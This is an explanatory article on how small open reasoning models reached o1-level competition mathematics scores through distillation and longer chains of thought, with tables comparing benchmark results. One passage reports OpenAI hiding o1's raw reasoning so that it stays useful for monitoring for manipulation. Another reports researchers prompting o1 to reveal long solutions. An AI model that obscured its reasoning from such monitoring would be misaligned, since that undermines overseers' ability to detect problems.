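# Small open reasoning models that matched earlier frontier scores by thinking longer

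## What is a small open reasoning model, and which scores did it match?

A small open reasoning model is a language model that anyone can download and run on one or a few graphics cards, and that writes out its working at length before answering. The first ones appeared in late 2024. By the end of January 2025, several had reached competition mathematics scores that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced for its first reasoning models in September 2024. Whether a model counts as matching OpenAI's depends on the test, how many attempts go into a score, and which of OpenAI's published figures is used for comparison.

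### Parameters, weights and memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the program running it picks one. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine that calculation. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Once training ends, the parameters are a large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

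OpenAI keeps the weights of its o1 models, the file needed to run them, on its own servers and lets customers send questions to the models. The developer of an open-weight model puts this file on the internet. Anyone can then run the model privately or train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) class R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as open in its weights only. For their own model, s1, they also published the training data and code. A model can spread without its training data or code, because the weights are enough to run and retrain it.

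Whether a model counts as small depends on how much memory it needs. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB. High-end graphics cards for home computers have 24 or 32 GB. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the model to 16 GB, so it fits on these cards but loses some accuracy. The card also needs room for the intermediate results that the program keeps for every token of the text so far, and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens.

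A model with 40 billion parameters takes 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is close to the limit for a 24 GB card, so 40 billion is a sensible upper limit for "small". A model with 70 billion takes 35 GB at the same precision. R1 is open but much too large to count as small. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 671 billion parameters, which take about 1,340 GB at 16 bits and 336 GB at 4. The model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may use a different 37 billion.

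### Working before the answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do little on a problem if it answers at once. Writing intermediate steps first gives it more computation, and each later step can build on the earlier ones. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. Researchers have known since 2022 that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" could make an ordinary language model write one and improve its answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain without such a prompt, to check its own steps, and to go back when one fails. The tokens in the chain are called thinking tokens, and the computation used to answer a question, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute.

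Guo and colleagues print an example from their training data. In the problem, a sum depends on a positive integer n, and its smallest possible value is an integer for exactly one n, which the model must find. The model works out that the smallest value is √(n⁴ + 289). It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and goes through its steps again, finding no error. It calls the integer m, so that m² − n⁴ = 289, and factors the left side into (m − n²)(m + n²). Since 289 is 17², the two factors can only be 1 and 289, or 17 and 17. With 17 and 17, n would be zero, which is not positive. With 1 and 289, n² is 144 and n is 12. Before answering, the model puts 12 back into the formula and gets √21,025 = 145, which is an integer as required. Much of the text is checking, though only the 12 would count on a test.

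### The models that set the scores

OpenAI released two reasoning models on 12 September 2024, o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method in general terms as large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two charts show accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation. o1-preview solved 44.6 per cent of that exam, up from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship.

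The same announcement includes scores for o1 itself, which nobody outside OpenAI could use yet. OpenAI called o1-preview an early version and, in a product notice the same day, presented the o1 results as evaluations of an update still in development (OpenAI, 2024). The finished o1 reached ChatGPT users in early December. Unless it noted otherwise, OpenAI produced the o1 target scores at the model's maximum setting for test-time compute.

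OpenAI did not release the weights of any of the three models. It also hid their raw chains of thought, apart from a few samples in the announcement, and showed users a summary written by the model instead. Its main argument for this was about safety. It wanted to be able to monitor the chains for signs of problems such as manipulation, and believed this would work only if it did not train the chains to look acceptable. It did not want to show users text that lacked such training. It also cited competitive advantage. Anyone who wanted to build a comparable model therefore knew what scores to aim for, but had no weights to start from and only a few samples of o1's reasoning to copy.

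OpenAI priced o1-mini, the smaller of its September models, 80 per cent below o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024). It said o1-mini's initial training concentrated on science and mathematics, followed by the same reinforcement learning as o1. o1-mini beat the larger o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics but lost to it on science questions, which OpenAI attributed to o1-mini's lack of broad world knowledge.

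### The tests

Developers most often quote scores on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, drawn from algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and other school topics. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and a blind guess is almost never right. The scale is coarse, because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

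MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, which OpenAI selected from a larger collection. Matching a frontier model's score on it is weaker evidence of ability than matching one on AIME. OpenAI said in September 2024 that recent frontier models did too well on this kind of problem for the scores to separate them. Muennighoff and colleagues report that Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 84.0 without any reasoning training, while o1-preview scores 85.5. On AIME 2024, the same two models score 26.7 and 44.6.

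GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer questions in their own fields, and they scored 69.7 per cent. It added that a higher score does not make a model more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The human score also depends on the conditions. Guo and colleagues report that experts with web access scored higher than R1, which got 71.5 per cent. Of the three tests, this one depends most on stored facts, which is where o1-mini fell behind.

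The usual measures for programming are LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of dated contest problems, so testers can choose only recent ones. Guo and colleagues used problems from August 2024 to January 2025 and list scores of 53.8 per cent for o1-mini and 63.4 per cent for o1. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives participants ratings similar to those in chess. Developers estimate a model's rating by simulating the contests and calculating what rating a human with the same results would have.

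A model's Codeforces rating depends a good deal on how the contests are simulated. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and reported ratings of 1258 for o1-preview, 1650 for o1-mini and 1673 for o1. Guo and colleagues used problems from ten of the site's second-division contests, with test cases written by experts, and reported 1820 for o1-mini, 170 points above OpenAI's figure. Since the rating alone doesn't show such differences, it is safer to compare Codeforces ratings only within one developer's table.

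### One attempt or sixty-four

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. The standard measure, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. With only 30 problems one run gives a shaky figure, and Guo and colleagues therefore average over k attempts at each problem:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

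Here pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise. A problem the model solves in 48 of 64 attempts counts as 0.75, and the score is the mean over all problems. The evaluation uses 64 attempts per problem for AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

Muennighoff and colleagues instead remove the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable token, and treat the resulting accuracy as equivalent to pass@1. Each AIME score for s1 is therefore based on 30 answers, compared with 1,920 for R1. Guo and colleagues had tried this setting but abandoned it because it made models with long outputs repeat themselves and made scores vary widely between successive versions of a model in training.

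In majority voting, the tester samples many answers to each problem but marks only the most frequent one. With 64 samples, the score is called cons@64, where "cons" is short for consensus. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ enough from one another that the correct answer is the most common. If a model finds the correct integer in 30 per cent of its attempts and no single wrong integer in more than 10 per cent, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.3, but a vote over 64 answers will almost always pick the correct one. Voting lowers the score on a problem when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

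According to OpenAI, voting raised o1-preview's AIME 2024 score from 44.6 to 56.7 per cent and o1's from 74.4 per cent on a single attempt to 83.3. Voting changed o1's GPQA Diamond score by less than a point and slightly lowered its score on the biology questions. OpenAI also sampled 1,000 answers per AIME problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, which raised o1's score to 93 per cent. Because o1's score on the same exam varies this much with the method, a small model that needs 64 votes to reach 74 per cent has not matched o1's single attempt in any useful sense.

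### Which scores, and whose

These are the single-attempt scores that the small models had to reach, in per cent, as Muennighoff and colleagues list them from OpenAI's reports.

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

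Scores for the same model name vary between sources. Guo and colleagues list o1 at 79.2 on AIME, not 74.4. Both figures are correct, but they are for different versions of o1. The 74.4 is for the unreleased September version, and the 79.2, which OpenAI (2024) published on 17 December, is for the version it was then starting to offer to developers. The December table also lists o1-preview at 42.0, down from 44.6, and OpenAI does not explain the change. Guo and colleagues list o1-mini at 63.6, while OpenAI lists it at 70.0.

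Whether a model counts as a match depends on which figure is used for the earlier model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, a procedure called distillation, and the resulting model scores 72.6 on AIME 2024. That beats either figure for o1-mini. It is about half a problem out of thirty below o1's lower figure of 74.4, which most people would accept as a match, but two problems below the higher figure of 79.2. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, at 50.0, and s1, at 56.7, beat o1-preview on AIME but not o1-mini.

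On GPQA Diamond, none of these small models comes near o1-preview's 73.3. The distilled model scored 62.1, s1 59.6 and QwQ-32B-Preview 54.5. So we can claim only that, by early 2025, small open models had matched o1-preview and o1-mini in competition mathematics, and had matched o1 if we use the lower of its two AIME scores.

A small model that equals o1 on AIME may score well below it, or above it, on another test. According to Epoch AI's *o1*, a results page from a research group that tracks AI progress, o1 solves 73 per cent of a mock AIME but 31 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, had pointed out the same contrast when it tested OpenAI's new models.

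The model being matched is also always an earlier one. DeepSeek released R1, which caught up with o1, on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, which at its highest effort setting beat o1 on AIME 2024, so the best available score had risen before most people had tried R1. Similarly, on 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters. Epoch AI gives it 136.8 on an index that combines many benchmarks, one point above o1-preview and well within the margin of error. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 on the same index.

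## How does a small model learn long reasoning by copying a larger one?

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model reached its AIME 2024 score by imitation alone. DeepSeek had a version of R1, the teacher, work through several hundred thousand problems, then trained a much smaller model, the student, to produce the same text. In distillation as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible output. Copying a reasoning model requires only the text it writes, so anyone who can read a teacher's chains of thought can train a student on them.

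### Collecting the examples

The developer starts with problems that have known answers. DeepSeek used mostly mathematics and programming problems, and had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each one several times. A program compared the final answers with the known ones or ran the code on test cases. When a fixed rule couldn't determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 judged whether it agreed with the reference answer. DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts, and removed those with chains of thought that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages.

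About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from the data it had used for V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the final set has 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics accounts for 395,285 of the examples, programming for 211,129, and science and logic together for only about 20,500. Producing the set took 5,000 graphics-card hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $10,000. DeepSeek also trained R1 itself on this set, so the students' examples cost nothing extra.

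Checking works only if the program can find the answer in the text. NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a January 2025 post by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that the team's program assumed the last block of code in a response was the solution, and marked only about 25 per cent of the teacher's answers to one set of programming problems as correct. After the team had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, rewrite the responses in a fixed layout, the figure rose above 90 per cent, which means the filter would otherwise have discarded most of the good examples.

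### The next-token loss

The student learns from these examples by the same next-token prediction as in its original training, except that the text to predict is now the teacher's response to a problem x. The loss measures how badly the student predicted the tokens that the teacher really wrote. For a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the student's probability. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make L smaller, so the largest corrections come where the student's habits differ most from the teacher's. An ordinary model that has finished a calculation tends to state the answer. If R1 wrote "Wait" at that point and went over its steps again, the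 student pays a high loss there, and training makes both the "Wait" and the checking after it more probable.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right, so correctness affects training only through the filter. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens, and the final number takes up only a few of them, so a wrong digit there raises the loss no more than an unexpected word anywhere else. During training, the student also makes every prediction from text that the teacher wrote. On a test it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes that the teacher would never have made, and it has had no practice in recovering from them.

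The loss is also bad at teaching a student when to stop, because the token that ends a response occurs once per example and counts as only one among thousands. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, found that repetition caused over 60 per cent of the failures of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long R1 texts. In one answer, a student wrote "wait" 577 times and one paragraph 180 times, and reached the length limit before giving a result.

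Zhang and colleagues found that the end marker was among the five most probable next tokens at the end of 87.5 per cent of repeated passages. They then raised its probability by a fixed rule, without retraining. For DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, this cut the average response on a set of competition problems by more than half, from 5,870 tokens to 2,616, while accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent.

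### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek trained four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta on the full set. Each student went through it two or three times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students, although Guo and colleagues expected it to raise the scores substantially.

The table gives single-attempt scores in per cent, except for Codeforces, where it gives ratings. The last column names the strongest of OpenAI's September 2024 releases that each student model equalled or beat on a test. The figures in the o1-mini row come from DeepSeek.

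| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | OpenAI scores reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 | none |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 | o1-preview on AIME, o1-mini on MATH-500 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 | o1-preview on AIME and MATH-500 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 | o1-mini on AIME and MATH-500 |
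| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 | o1-mini on all but Codeforces |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 | o1-mini on all but Codeforces |
| *o1-mini* | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 | |

The 14B model matches o1-mini on AIME only if we use DeepSeek's figure for o1-mini. OpenAI reported 70.0, which is slightly above the 14B model's score. No student model reached o1's score on any of the five tests, although the 32B model came within a point of o1's lower published score on MATH-500.

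The smallest student solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only half as many LiveCodeBench problems. This unevenness may be partly due to its base model. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B students on Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B students on the general Qwen2.5. The 7B model beats the similar-sized Llama student on AIME and loses to it on both programming tests, as we would expect from a mathematics specialist. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

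With that reservation, mathematics scores improve most at the smaller sizes. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 27 points on AIME, going to 14 billion adds another 14, and going to 32 billion adds only 3, less than one problem is worth. Programming scores keep rising up to 32 billion. The 70B Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student but clearly beats it only on the fact-heavy GPQA Diamond.

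Majority voting over 64 answers per problem removes the AIME gap between the 7B and 32B students, with both scoring 83.3% (25 of 30 problems). The 7B model can evidently solve most of the problems that the 32B model can, but less reliably.

### Cheaper copies

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so researchers who wanted to copy it could not read them, as DeepSeek could with its own model. In November 2024, about ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *O1 Replication Journey*, Part 2, that careful prompting could still make o1 write out long solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o-mini had expanded into detailed steps, then on tens of thousands of the long solutions from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

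An academic group had roughly equalled o1-preview on this exam without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. A lead of one problem does not show that the copy was better, and with 72 billion parameters it was not a small model. Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their own result. They suspected that other groups were distilling o1 without admitting it, and warned that a field relying on this "shortcut" stays dependent on whoever builds the teacher models.

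By January 2025, an open model whose chains of thought anyone could read, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, was available as a teacher. NovaSky used it to produce about 17,000 examples, including some 10,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in programming, and discarded the incorrect ones. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors and cost about $450. The resulting model, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, scored 43.3 on AIME 2024, up from 16.7 before the training. This was higher than the 40.0 NovaSky lists for o1-preview but just below OpenAI's own figure of 44.6. On GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored 56.8, far behind o1-preview's 75.2.

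The $450 covers only the computer rental for the final training run. It excludes the computing used to generate and rewrite the examples and to run failed experiments, as well as what Alibaba spent on the teacher and on the student's original training. A developer who already has those models and the published examples could repeat the final run for about $450, and that is the price that matters for how far such models can spread.

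DeepSeek released R1 later the same month, and the company Bespoke Labs quickly repeated NovaSky's approach with R1 as the teacher. According to the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, its model, Bespoke-32B, was trained on 17,000 examples, the same number as Sky-T1, and scored 63.3 on AIME 2024. That is 20 points above Sky-T1 and only 9 below DeepSeek's own 32B student, which had nearly fifty times as much data.

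### Do the examples teach reasoning or activate it?

Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to train s1. They suggested that the ability to reason is already in the model after pretraining, and that a few good examples activate it. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a model reads trillions of tokens, including a great deal of worked reasoning. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek similarly write that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that V3's pretraining text contained many examples of reasoning.

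The best support for this view comes from an experiment with 920 examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 once. They kept every response, including roughly 134 that end in a wrong answer. They then trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained, on these responses. After five passes through the data, its average score on AIME 2024 had risen from 16.8 to 61.2. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the release of Qwen2.5, it rose from 8.3 to 50.0 (52.9 in another of the study's tables).

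The student probably didn't learn much new mathematics from 920 problems. It can't have learned any biology or chemistry from them, yet its score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 34.9 to 60.0. Some of that gain may only reflect practice in giving an answer in the expected form, which base models are bad at. NovaSky measured 45.5 for the version of the same model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The student still scored about 15 points higher than that version after training on mathematics alone. Huang and colleagues found no sign of new factual knowledge either. After they fine-tuned a 72B Qwen model on 10,750 examples of long reasoning, its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, went from 10.6 to 10.4 per cent.

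The base model could already solve 46.9 per cent of the AIME problems at least once in eight attempts. Its attempts averaged 1,148 tokens, or about 9,200 for all eight, while the distilled model wrote nearly 14,000 tokens in a single attempt. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying several approaches within one response and noticing which of them works. But the distilled model scored 61.2 per cent, so it also solved some problems that the base model did not solve in eight short attempts.

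Hu and colleagues think the student picked up new behaviour from its teacher. The base model almost never wrote "wait" or "alternatively", while the distilled model used such words about as often as R1. To find out whether the words mattered, they blocked the most characteristic ones, including "maybe" and "but". The score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3. Using GPT-4o to count, they also found a little over half as many changes of approach and moments of self-checking. Despite the block, the student sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese.

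So the student had learned more than a set of words. The behaviour may not have been new to it, though, because web text includes many people changing their minds halfway through a problem. A base model may be able to write that way but not do so in a mathematics solution, because the solutions in its training text are mostly tidy. I don't expect this experiment to show whether a model with 32 billion parameters learned the behaviour from the larger model or was already capable of it.

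If training examples only activate abilities a model already has, 1,000 of them should work nearly as well as 800,000 for a student of any size. Smaller students are a better test of this idea. Zhang and colleagues list scores for Qwen students trained on s1's 1,000 examples next to scores for DeepSeek's students, which were trained on 800,000.

| Student size | MATH-500, 1,000 examples | MATH-500, 800,000 examples | AIME 2024, 1,000 examples | AIME 2024, 800,000 examples |
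|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| 7B | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14B | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32B | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

The AIME scores in the table are imprecise. They correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests one attempt at each, and they differ from DeepSeek's averages by 11 points or more, some higher and some lower. But 6.7 per cent is only two problems out of thirty, and DeepSeek's figure for its 1.5B student, 28.9 per cent, is more than four times as high, even though it is lower than the table's.

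MATH-500 has enough problems for a steadier comparison. The larger data set adds 4 points at 32 billion parameters and 39 at 1.5 billion. Some of that difference comes from the starting models, since DeepSeek's two smallest students began as mathematics specialists and the others did not. At 14 billion, where both students began as general models, the gap is still 11 points. NovaSky saw a similar result with less data. Its models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves.

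"Activation" thus fairly describes what happens at 32 billion parameters, where a few hundred examples bring most of the improvement. A 1.5B model seems to have much less to activate. It needs hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, and is probably learning mathematics from them as well as how to work through problems. The supply of examples therefore matters much more for a very small reasoning model than the $450 training run suggests.

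### Choosing the teacher and the data

The jump from Sky-T1 to Bespoke-32B suggests that a better teacher can make up for a lack of data. The s1 team's second data set tests this more directly, because it keeps the same 1,000 questions but replaces the answers from Google's Gemini with R1's. In Zhang and colleagues' table, this change raises MATH-500 scores by 3 to 5 points at every model size from 3 to 32 billion parameters. R1's longer answers also made small student models repeat themselves more, which wasted tokens.

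In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), Tian, Ji and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They had three teachers answer the same 1.89 million questions, repeating each question until a response passed an automatic check. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's responses.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
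| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 |

All three students were trained on the same questions and only on answers that had passed the check, yet their AIME 2025 scores differ by up to 19 points. DeepSeek's own student had the same base model as the one in the R1 row and fewer than half as many examples, and it scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. At this size, more than doubling the number of examples from R1 seems not to have raised the score on that exam, while changing the teacher raised it by 13 points.

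The winning teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, is Tian and colleagues' own model, so an independent replication would be useful. It has 32 billion parameters, as many as its student and about a twentieth as many as R1. Sky-T1's teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, was also no larger than its student. A teacher needs to reason well but doesn't need to be large, so a developer with one good small model can use it to train others.

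It is less clear why AM-Thinking-v1 was the better teacher. Tian and colleagues point to the low perplexity of its responses, which they take as a sign of quality. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and is calculated as e raised to the average next-token loss. AM-Thinking-v1's responses had a mean perplexity of 2.5, against 2.9 for R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3. The low value could equally mean that the text was closer to what a Qwen model would write anyway, and so easier for this student to learn. Perplexity can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3's responses were slightly less predictable than R1's but still produced the better student on three of the four tests.

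The evidence on which examples to keep is weaker. Hu and colleagues did well with training examples that had 15 per cent wrong answers, so a strict filter is not essential, but they did not train a second student on only the correct ones to measure the effect of the errors. NovaSky reports that adding programming examples to a mathematics set lowered the AIME score from 43.3 to 36.7, and that harder problems of both kinds restored it. The drop is two problems out of thirty, too few to show that the two subjects interfere with each other.

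## Does thinking longer by itself raise the score?

Most student models scored higher after learning to write long chains of thought. Length may not have been the cause, because the same training also changed what the models wrote. A better test keeps the model fixed and changes only how long it thinks. In such experiments, cutting a chain short makes the model get many more questions wrong, but forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point adds few or no correct answers.

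### Why written steps help

Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek's models are all transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model sends the text through the layers once, in order. s1 and DeepSeek's 32B student were both built on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a single pass has to fit all the steps into those 64 layers.

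Writing out intermediate results lets a model do more sequential computation than one pass through its layers allows. Each token it generates becomes input to the next pass, so a result that took all 64 layers to compute can be the starting point for another 64. The result also stays in the text, so the model can still attend to it and check it 3,000 tokens later.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a hundred times. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to make one small update at a time. If it must name the final position immediately, it has to process all the swaps in one pass. It can reduce the depth it needs by combining swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but that depth still grows with the number of swaps. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no network of fixed depth and reasonable size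 can solve this puzzle for lists of every length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 how much written steps loosen the limit. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup puzzle and anything else that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading of the input. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to reproduce any circuit of T logic gates. They also trained small transformers on puzzles like the cups, and shallow ones did far better with written steps than without.

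These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters. They don't show that training finds those parameters, or that a model uses its extra tokens well. For example, the student model that wrote one paragraph 180 times had plenty of serial computation but used much of it to repeat itself.

### One long chain or many separate answers

A model can also use more computation by answering the same question many times. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all the texts a model could write as a branching tree. A program can extend a single branch, complete many branches and choose among the answers, or score unfinished branches and continue only the promising ones. On a single branch, the model can build on its earlier results, but it has to detect its own early mistakes. When the answers are separate, neither mistakes nor discoveries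 carry over from one to another.

DeepSeek compared long chains of thought with voting over multiple answers on 366 problems from 93 mathematics contests held in 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 solved 61.8 per cent of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with an average of 711 output tokens. Voting over 16 answers per problem barely improved GPT-4o's score, even though 16 answers use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 does. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

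Comparing R1 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the models come from different companies and DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to reason. DeepSeek's V3 is a closer match, since it has the same base model as R1. V3 scored 39.2 on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because R1 had received training that V3 had not.

We can't learn whether longer thinking helps or hurts by comparing R1's long chains with its short ones, because hard problems both lengthen the chain and make failure more likely. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so its chains were longest where its success rates were lowest.

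Voting raises scores much more for models that already reason well. It raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 and helped DeepSeek's 7B student even more. GPT-4o rarely finds the right answer to an AIME problem, so that answer rarely wins the vote. GPT-4o's result therefore doesn't show that one long chain is always a better use of computation than many separate ones.

When a model answers the same problem many times, the difficulty is often choosing among the answers. Hariri and colleagues had each of 20 configurations of open reasoning models answer 120 contest problems 80 times each. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did best on a single attempt, solving 75.6 per cent of the problems. At least one of its 80 answers was correct for 91.7 per cent of them, but voting solved only 78.3 per cent. Choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model lowered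 the score to 65.8 per cent. A small model may therefore generate many more correct answers than it can identify.

### The cost of one answer

A common rule of thumb for the computation behind a response is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. If a model with 32 billion parameters writes 8,793 tokens, as R1 did on average, it needs 2 × 32 billion × 8,793, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. An answer of 711 tokens from the same model would need about 4.5 × 10¹³, so one long chain costs as much as twelve short answers. The formula leaves out the work of looking back at earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. For a model of this shape and a chain of this length, that adds roughly a tenth.

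An H100 can in principle carry out this many operations in under a second, but generating the text takes far longer. The card has to read all the weights from its memory for every token, and it can't start on a token before it has the previous one. With the model compressed to 16 GB, a home graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second needs at least 16 milliseconds per token, or well over two minutes for the whole chain. It could write several separate answers at once in almost the same time as one, since each reading of the weights serves all of them. So a long chain takes longer than a set of short answers even when both require the same number of operations.

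### How the s1 team chose 1,000 questions

The best-known attempt to control thinking time directly is s1. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to train a good reasoning model whose score rises when it thinks longer. They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Over half came from a collection of online mathematics problems, and others came from past AIME exams, science olympiads, Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics and job interviews at trading firms. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question.

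The team then narrowed the questions down in stages. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. To keep only difficult questions, the team discarded any that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, solved. This left 24,496, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted by subject. A program repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, strongly favouring questions with long Gemini chains. These questions, plus 384 taken directly from sources the team trusted, made a set of 1,000 covering 50 subjects, which the team called s1K.

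Only 53.6 per cent of Gemini's answers in s1K are correct, according to the team's automatic grading. The team kept the incorrect answers because it wanted the student model to learn how to work through a problem. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

To test the selection, the team trained the same model on other sets. These are the scores in per cent.

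| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The full pool of about 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

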